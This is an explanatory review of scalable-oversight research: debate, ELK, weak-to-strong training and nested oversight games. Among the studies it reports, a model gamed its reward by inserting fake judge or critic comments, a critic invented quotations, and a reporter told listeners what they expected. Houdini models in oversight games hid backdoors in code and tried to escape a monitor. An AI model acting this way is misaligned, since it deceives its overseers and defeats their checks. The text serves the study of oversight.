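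Debate worked only in the pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that the critic's opening statement provided all the benefit and that further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies mostly on the later rounds.

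In July, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, tested having models cooperate instead of compete. The researchers collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The models then tried to work out together why they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges got about 20% right alone, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading two separate cases, and 62.1% after reading these discussions.

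The debate result is poor, since a judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would get 50%. The judges also contributed little to the 62.1%, because the two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 such cases that Jiang and colleagues counted. Always taking the better model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, though a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model was better. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than collaboration. Collaboration also assumes that both models are honest, and it gives a judge little protection when they agree on something false.

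All these studies used models that had already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model through debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the job. A Gemini model learned to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

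Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge or a critic had written them. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic in training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

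Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think training through debate will probably lead to such tricks by default. The researchers eventually limited critiques to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to accuse Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply offset much of the damage.

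In a side experiment more relevant to explanation, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice's solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although a model trained only to tell right solutions from wrong ones learned to do it well. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. Being able to identify the right answer evidently doesn't make a model good at persuading a weaker one of it, and M4 would face much the same task with M3.

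### People and models as judges

In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and machine judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Across all the experiments, 507 people each chose a statement before and after reading.

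Some of the model judges answered normally. Others had instructions to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the cases and false in the rest. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
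| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an assigned belief | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with an assigned belief | 52.3% | 50.8% | No |

Debate clearly helped people, though their accuracy ended only a little above the 50% that guessing would give. When small groups voted after reading, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who questioned a single adviser instead didn't improve.

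The title is a bit too sweeping about models, since two in the table improved significantly. The comparison between people and models is also not like for like. Most of the ordinary model judges probably knew the facts from their training, so they had little room to improve. The models with assigned beliefs had instructions both to keep to a point of view and to revise it if the reasons were good enough, so some of their failures may just reflect confusion about which to do. Carro and colleagues also note that several judges were close to the debaters in ability. It is harder to explain away the result for Gemma-3-4B, a small model whose accuracy fell from 72% to no better than chance after it read arguments from a much stronger model.

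### Models in the middle of a chain

This matters for a chain because M3, M2 and M1 all have to judge what they receive. If debate helps people more reliably than it helps models, it may work best at the last link, where P is the judge. But by then M3 or M2 may already have accepted a bad explanation and passed it down, in which case even a well-run debate before P would be about the wrong explanation.

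The results don't rule out debate at the middle links, but developers would have to test each receiver separately. Before relying on M2 as a judge, they could measure, based on Elasky and colleagues' two conditions, whether the critic is better than M2 at spotting wrong answers and whether M2 still checks answers itself when a critic is present. These tests would require problems with known answers, and M2 might behave differently on other problems.

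Explanations are probably passed along a chain more reliably when each capability gap is small, but a critic barely better than the judge has little to add. Carro and colleagues point out that in the 2024 experiments, debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was the same model as the debaters and when it was much weaker. If debate needs a moderate gap, a chain that relies on it can't have very many links. This is tentative because nobody has systematically varied the gap in a chain of explanations. In a study of nested oversight, debate succeeded more often than three other methods, but its success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

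Adding more judges at each link may not help much. Carro and colleagues found no reliable difference between panels of three judges and panels of seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the judges who were wrong switched more often than those who were right. A chain that uses panels should therefore draw its judges from different models, which would also make it less likely that they all miss the same flaw.

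Another option is to leave out the middle judges. In the original proposal, the strongest models debate directly in front of a person, and each dispute is supposed to narrow until the person can settle it. This may be better than a chain for someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer, at least where obfuscated arguments aren't a problem.

### What a judge has understood

Debate doesn't require the judge to understand why the winning answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a program that comes down to which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up and pick the right winner without having read the program. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a stronger hope, that whenever people rely on a model's answer, the process ends with a person who "fully understood why that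 answer is correct".

Irving and colleagues also consider a more extreme case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows to one inference. Suppose the debaters agree that one thing is the "left adjoint" of another, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can still conclude that the thing is unique. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't know and whether a debater could hide a flaw from them. Even a judge who gets everything right gains assurance about the proof but almost no understanding of it.

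The judge in the prime-counting debate is in a similar position. After ruling that 15 isn't prime, the judge knows that Alice's total of seven was wrong but not that the right total is six. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had to dispute a true claim, and the judge would have confirmed only that one claim. Its confirmation would be evidence for the whole count only if Bob was good enough to find any mistake in it.

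Carro and colleagues came closest to testing understanding. They had some people read a debate about one part of a topic and then answer a question about another part. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the question the debate had covered, but the result wasn't statistically distinguishable from guessing. Even if they had clearly done better than guessing, they could have done so by picking up one general fact, such as that supersonic airliners had actually flown.

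Zhang and colleagues seek only assurance that a claim is true, which they call "verifiability without transparency". Their method uses a single model with no opponent. A person checks one detail of their choice at a time, accepts the claim once passed checks provide enough evidence, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. This limits the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model does, provided that people know how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how often checkers make mistakes. Several small checks can work better than one large one if they are sufficiently easier to do. The researchers have tested the procedure only with a model in the person's place. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

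In that protocol, a clarifying question can guide later checks but doesn't count as evidence. Someone trying to understand the answer would probably spend most of their time on such questions. A debate judge has even less reason to ask them once the winner is clear. To use debate for explanation, developers would have to continue the debate after the verdict, let P choose which branches to explore, and then test P on cases that neither debater had mentioned.

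## Eliciting latent knowledge and the explainer that says what its listener expects

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all train a model on the judgements of people who have had help. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what could still go wrong if these methods worked as well as anyone could hope. They conclude that a model could know something important that the people and their helpers can't discover, and that nothing in its training would favour reporting it. People usually call this problem ELK, after the title's initials. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded.

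### The diamond and the camera

The report describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. The vault is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted video was rated highly.

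People can't follow the more complicated sequences of actions. Some sequences might keep the diamond safe, while others might let a thief swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted videos could look exactly the same. The owners could add more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an endless race to install sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

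The predictor has to take account of the picture in front of the lens to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. In that sense it "knows" about the theft. This knowledge is latent, meaning that it affects the prediction but doesn't appear in it. The problem is to train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

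An honest "no" would be enough for the owners to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked. So a solution to ELK would mainly provide assurance. It would still be very useful in an explanation chain, because M3 could ask whether M4 knows of a flaw in its answer and rely on the reply. But P would need much more to understand the answer.

### Two reporters with the same training record

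The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with cases people can judge. A weak AI operates the vault, and people can see everything that happens, including clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. The reporter learns to match their answers. The developers then hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people can't judge.

Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's conclusions about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

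| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | A diamond | "It's in the room" | "It's in the room" |
| The thief takes it openly | An empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | "It's gone" | "It's in the room" |

The two reporters differ only in the last case. If a case like that got into the training data, people would label it wrongly, and training would favour the simulator.

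### Why the wrong reporter may be easier to learn

Training rewards the reporter for matching people's answers, which is what the simulator does. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, a perfect simulator will copy their mistakes and score higher than a perfect translator, which will disagree with them on that 1%.

Even if people never make a mistake, the simulator may be simpler than the translator. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, which gets harder as the predictor becomes more complex. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a simulator takes a million parameters, and that a translator takes 100,000 for a small predictor and ten million for a huge one. A developer who favours simple reporters will get a translator for the small predictor and a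 simulator for the huge one, where honesty matters more.

Developers could instead favour reporters that compute quickly. This may favour the translator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, but it can fail when what people will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then decides whether to steal the real one. People will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief does, so a reporter can save time by saying it is safe without working out whether it was stolen.

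These are worst-case arguments. The researchers play a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a single plausible case where it fails. The game can't show how often ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments show that training can favour answers people will believe, but the models may not have known the right answers, so the experiments aren't a clear example of a human simulator.

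### The expected story in a chain

In an explanation chain, M3 takes the place of the person watching the video. Suppose M4 correctly predicts that a new drug will slow a disease. It bases the prediction on a pattern in thousands of measurements, and M3 has no concept for that pattern. Several older drugs for the disease block a certain protein, and the new one also blocks it slightly. If training rewards M4 for explanations that M3 accepts, M4 may learn to write that the drug works by blocking the protein. M3 follows this easily, answers questions about it correctly and restates it for M2. M2 restates it for M1, and M1 explains it to P.

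Every link after the first is faithful to what it received, so someone who compared E3 with E4, and E2 with E3, would find nothing wrong. Making the later gaps smaller wouldn't help, because the real reasons for the answer never entered the chain. P gets a correct answer and clearly understands the explanation, but the explanation gives the wrong reason for the answer.

Other models in the chain can do this too. M3, for example, might receive the real grounds but give M2 the more familiar story about the protein. If developers reward the whole chain for satisfying P, all the models may learn to supply what P expects.

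A false story can still make false predictions. If the drug worked by blocking the protein, a similar drug that doesn't block it should fail, and a laboratory could test that. M4's own prediction of the result would be weaker evidence, since M4 could give whatever answer fits its story. Christiano and colleagues consider having people compare a reporter's answers across many situations to look for suspicious patterns. They suspect a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but that it might need more computing power than an honest one. They leave open whether developers could exploit that difference.

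### Teaching people until they can judge

Better labels might also help. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool observers and then label what really happened. If people could think of a hundred software flaws, the operator might use one that an observer doesn't check for, and a reporter that imitates the observer would get the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws, would do well in training and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

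The report's next strategy is much closer to an explanation chain. AI assistants help people learn until they understand as much about the world as the predictor does. People then use what they learned to operate the vault, and can correctly label cases that would have fooled them before. The report calls this learning "doing science", which includes reading and argument as well as experiments. It assumes that methods such as debate have made the assistants competent and honest.

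The counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. It can make a change that improves predictions even if nobody could understand it, while scientists can only add ideas they understand. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost much more to train. If the budget runs out before people understand what the predictor has learned, a reporter can simulate the best-informed people the budget could produce. It will answer every training question correctly and still fail to report tampering that those people would miss.

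This counterexample depends on a strict limit on computing power. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computing power than training the AI without it, because otherwise developers might skip it. The limit matters less for explaining a single famous proof. People need to learn only the part of M4's knowledge that the proof uses, and they may be willing to use far more computing power to explain the proof than M4 used to find it. The counterexample is a stronger objection if people want to understand every decision M4 makes.

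### Concepts with no counterpart

Instead of doing science, people could try to adopt the predictor's picture of the world, but that picture may not contain a diamond or anything else they want to ask about. This problem is called ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world, and two ontologies are mismatched when concepts in one have no clear counterpart in the other.

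For example, in the 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier and many other scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Modern physics explains heat by the motion of molecules. Suppose a model uses only modern physics and has to answer questions from a chemist of that time. If the chemist asks which of two bodies is hotter, the model can translate the question, because temperature corresponds roughly to the average energy of the molecules' motion. But if the chemist asks how much caloric a cannon contains, the model has no value to look up, because modern physics doesn't include caloric.

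Training might not expose the problem. When people mix hot and cold water, the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, so treating heat as a fluid called caloric that moves between them gives the right temperatures. A reporter trained on such cases could learn to talk about caloric as the chemist would and be right every time. It would go wrong on friction. In 1798, Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon seemed to produce heat for as long as the boring continued, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid stored in the metal.

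A good explainer would have to persuade the chemist to stop asking about caloric. A chain that rewards each model for answering in its listener's terms would discourage this, and that would do the most harm when the listener's concepts were most mistaken.

Christiano and colleagues don't think such a deep difference in physics is likely. They worry more about messy differences, where parts of a model's thinking don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept. But they see some hope. If aliens gave people the program that runs the universe, it might take only a few years to work out which parts correspond to familiar objects, even if discovering the program's rules would have taken tens of thousands of years. But the researchers wanted a procedure for finding the right correspondence in any model, and they didn't have one.

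### A chain of reporters

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, several entrants suggested training a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter. For a very simple predictor, a translator may be the easiest reporter to learn. If the next predictor is only slightly different, adjusting the translator should be easier than replacing it with a simulator, and so on up the series.

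ARC's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A model can predict the grid by calculating every cell, or by tracking "gliders", which are patterns that move across it. There may be no useful method in between. A predictor that calculates cells could start to rely on gliders so slightly that its predictions barely change. Its reporter would still need a complete new translation for gliders, and simulating a person might be easier for that part. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

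This is a serious problem for explanation chains, because a small gap in ability doesn't guarantee a small gap in concepts. M4 could score only slightly higher than M3 on every test and still reach some answers in a way M3 can't follow.

Other entrants proposed training the model on the verdicts of increasingly careful judges, hoping it would learn to answer as a perfect judge would. Developers could label each verdict with how careful the judge was. ARC objected that a model might behave badly when given a label that never occurred in training.

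Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something similar with one-digit additions. They trained a model to judge whether a user's sum was right, but also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong sums. A label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When given a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. People can easily check these sums, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that people lack, but it shows that a model can sometimes respond sensibly to a stricter evaluator than any it saw in training.

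### Explanations that people don't read

ARC later looked for ways to detect when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. In the vault example, the camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, describes this work as mostly on hold because nobody has been able to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

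Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on estimating how a model will behave from its internal structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by running the model and waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

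People can understand that example, but ARC expects most of the structure in a neural network to be too complex for them. So it wants explanations in a formal language, which might be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to calculate the risk. This would give people assurance without anyone trying to understand the network, so ARC's research has moved away from the purpose of an explanation chain, which is to help people understand.

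When a network's parameters are random, ARC has methods that often beat running the model. Trained networks are much harder. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. ARC plans to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms. According to the same account, someone still has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, which is much like the distinction between the two reporters.

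### Models trained to report their own computations

Other researchers have tried to train reporters directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, got their training answers by experimenting on the model they wanted to explain. They asked three kinds of question:

- **What does an internal feature respond to?** If it becomes active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
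- **What happens if part of the model's internal state changes?** The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed.
- **Did a hint affect the answer?** They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, then removed it and compared the answers.

The researchers then trained a copy of the model and a different model to predict these results. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer exactly right when explaining Qwen3-8B.

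| Question | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the internal state | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The model could explain itself better than the other model could, but only after training. In the test on internal features, the researchers had models describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 if the researchers first trained a mapping between the two Llama models' internal states. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0, about the same as the trained copy.

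Similar internal states therefore seem to matter more than ability or being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that results like these follow from the architecture and aren't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. Its reason is that a model already works with its own internal states, while another model has to learn to interpret them. This may help an explanation chain, because if M3 is closely related to M4, it might learn to read M4's internal state instead of relying on what M4 writes.

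The method also avoids one cause of human simulators. The answers about internal changes and hints come from experiments, so a model that only predicted what people believe would score badly. But researchers can train on these questions only because they already have a way to answer them, and the questions cover small parts of a computation, which is much less than explaining why a proof works. The feature descriptions also have to use human words, so a feature with no human counterpart might get the nearest familiar label.

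A model that reads another model's internal state can also end up reporting its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for putting internal states into words. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the better method was right 64% of the time with Llama 3 and 61% with Ministral. The same models scored 64% and 68% when given only the original text. When the reading model had facts that the other model lacked, it often made up answers from its own knowledge. M3 could do the same when reading M4's internal state, and produce an expected explanation even if M4 had written nothing misleading.

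Evidence about whether models have special access to themselves is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations from other model families do, even when those models are stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained on a fixed set of explanations can describe its own changed behaviour better than those explanations do. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models are no better at predicting the setting that controls their own randomness than at predicting it for other models.

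*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when its input changes, much like the laboratory test of the second drug. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the program only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

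The researchers gave another AI three tools for reading a model's internal state and asked it to predict the effects of such changes, but none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly made the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect. Training models to make yes-or-no predictions about how changes would affect their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. The results were weaker and mixed when the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, as M4 would have to.

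## Ladders of supervisors from weak models to strong ones

Most of the experiments described so far tested one link at a time. Testing whether several small steps work better than one large step requires a series of increasingly capable models. OpenAI tested such a series in 2023, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculated how well a longer series of overseers would do. In both cases weaker models supervise stronger ones. Explanations pass from stronger models to weaker ones, so only some of the results apply to them.

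### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

OpenAI wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so it put a small model in the place of the people:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
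3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

If the student only learned to copy, it would end up exactly as good as its supervisor. OpenAI hoped for more, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its general training. It may need the labels only to pick up what the task is. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

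PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46. Before this training, the students had averaged 75.1%, which was below their supervisors' score.

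OpenAI used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The student models almost always beat the weaker models that supervised them, but by very different amounts. OpenAI then tried what it called bootstrapping, in which the weakest model labels data for a slightly larger one, that model labels data for the next, and so on. Each ladder had two models between the first supervisor and the final student.

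| Task | PGR in one step | As the gap widened, PGR | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rose or stayed level | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% across small gaps | Fell | Clear improvement, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10% | Rose or stayed level | None |

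Intermediate models helped with chess, where one wide gap lost more than several narrow ones, but did little elsewhere. The simple loss formula for Armstrong's chain would predict this pattern. The results for language tasks and ChatGPT replies came from preliminary experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the chess result.

On the language tasks, changing the training method helped much more than adding models did. OpenAI rewarded the student for making confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

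The method works partly because it discourages copying. On the ChatGPT task, students far more capable than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they began to learn the supervisors' mistakes. This happened before they had seen all the training data once. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. But OpenAI warned that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, which could make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for these students. Models that copied those human mistakes would behave like the human simulator in the diamond example.

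### Later tests of the ladder

The chess result has held up, though the benefit of the ladder alone looks small. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that chose the best move in 6.9% of chess puzzles. They used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model, either directly or through models of intermediate size. They also tried filtering the labels with a small network that estimates from the supervisor's internal state whether each label is right, so that the student trains only on the labels most likely to be correct.

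| How the largest model was trained | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly on the smallest model's labels | 38.1% |
| Through the ladder | 39.1% |
| Directly on the smallest model's filtered labels | 44.1% |
| Directly on filtered labels from a model of 8 billion parameters | 46.1% |
| Through the ladder, filtering at each step | 48.2% |
| On the puzzle collection's own answers | 40.0% |

The ladder added one point without the filter and about four with it. The filter alone added six. Filtered labels from a weak model could beat the official answers partly because the official answers aren't perfect. Many of the moves that the filter kept but the collection marked as wrong were at least as good as the official move, according to a chess engine. But most of the gain came from which puzzles the filter selected, since the student did almost as well when the researchers put the official answers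 back on the same puzzles.

Training the filter requires some problems with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a filter trained on one collection of mathematics problems also worked on a harder one, but filters worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For a question that no person can answer, developers would have to train the filter on easier questions and hope that it still detected mistakes on the hard one.

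Other studies have found that students do not reliably beat their supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain training on weak labels often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the kind of data changes. They did better by combining several supervisors and learning during training how much weight to give each. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its mathematical framework, that training on weak labels does not reliably lead to the right answers, however much data there is, because the labels are biased. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

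The poor result on people's preferences now looks less like a fixed limit. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on similar data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, running experiments and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The supervisor and student were both small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried another of the agents' top ideas on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. On a mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right and could score well without using the weak supervisor, so the researchers used the preference data for the main experiment.

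### A label is not an explanation

Each of these students received a list of answers, and none explained anything. The training worked because it brought out abilities that the student mostly had already. In an explanation chain, the weaker model receives the explanation and may lack the abilities it needs, so M3 has to learn something new from M4. A high PGR is not evidence that M3 could do this.

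The experimental design would carry over well, though. Researchers could test M3 on new questions about an answer before and after it reads M4's explanation, and compare the improvement with M4's score. If M3 scored 40% before reading and 55% after, and M4 scored 80%, the explanation would have recovered 15 points of the 40-point gap, or about 38%. Measuring this across narrow and wide gaps would help developers judge whether intermediate models were worth adding, as the one-step results did for chess. Researchers would also have to give M3 the answer without the explanation, to find out how much of the improvement came from the answer alone.

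### Overseers and escape artists

Engels and colleagues studied a different kind of ladder, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger model that may be trying to deceive it. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. They call this nested scalable oversight, and they tried to quantify it. It is similar to Armstrong's chain.

They treat each act of oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the model trying to get past it. Up to 14 language models played both roles in four games:

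- **Mafia:** a group tries to identify the one player who is secretly working against it.
- **Debate:** a judge tries to pick the right side after two models argue.
- **Backdoor code:** a reviewer looks for a harmful change hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

From the results, the researchers gave every model two Elo scores for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts who will win:

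chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 100 points behind wins about 36% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until models were able enough to play, rise in a straight line as general ability increased, and level off once more ability made no difference. Scores on a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

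In Mafia, more capable models were better in both roles, but Guards improved faster. In debate and wargames, Guards improved while Houdinis stayed about the same. Backdoor code was the worrying case, because Houdinis improved much faster than Guards. They improved because stronger models were more likely to write a harmful change that worked, though they were no better at hiding their changes.

### Splitting a gap into steps

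Let G be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and suppose that a point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in either role. Let A be the Guard's advantage, in points, over a Houdini of equal general ability. If n equal steps cover the gap, every step has to succeed, and the chance of overall success is:

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Each extra step makes G/n smaller, so each Guard faces a weaker opponent. But it also adds another game a Guard must win. The table shows an example with G = 500 and A = 200.

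| Steps | Guard's position in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best here, but they barely improve on one. The Guard's advantage is so small that it loses often even when the gaps are narrow, and each added step is another chance to lose. If the gap is 800 points and the Guard's advantage is 600, one step succeeds 24% of the time and four steps succeed 68% of the time. With no advantage, one step is always best, because the Guard wins each game in a longer series at most half the time.

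The formula has no neat solution for the best n, so Engels and colleagues tried every n from 1 to 20. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the chance of failure at each step is close to 10^((G/n − A)/400), and the overall chance of failure is about n times that. This is smallest when n = G × ln(10)/400, which means steps of about 174 points each. A gap of 1,500 points would need about nine steps.

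In this calculation, each link adds a fixed risk, the chance that the overseer fails even against a model of equal ability. A ladder therefore needs a task that favours the overseer before it needs more models. An explanation chain similarly depends on whether a reader can catch a misleading explanation written by a model of its own ability. If the reader can do so only half the time, adding links to protect against deception will do more harm than good.

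### The rates at a gap of 400 points

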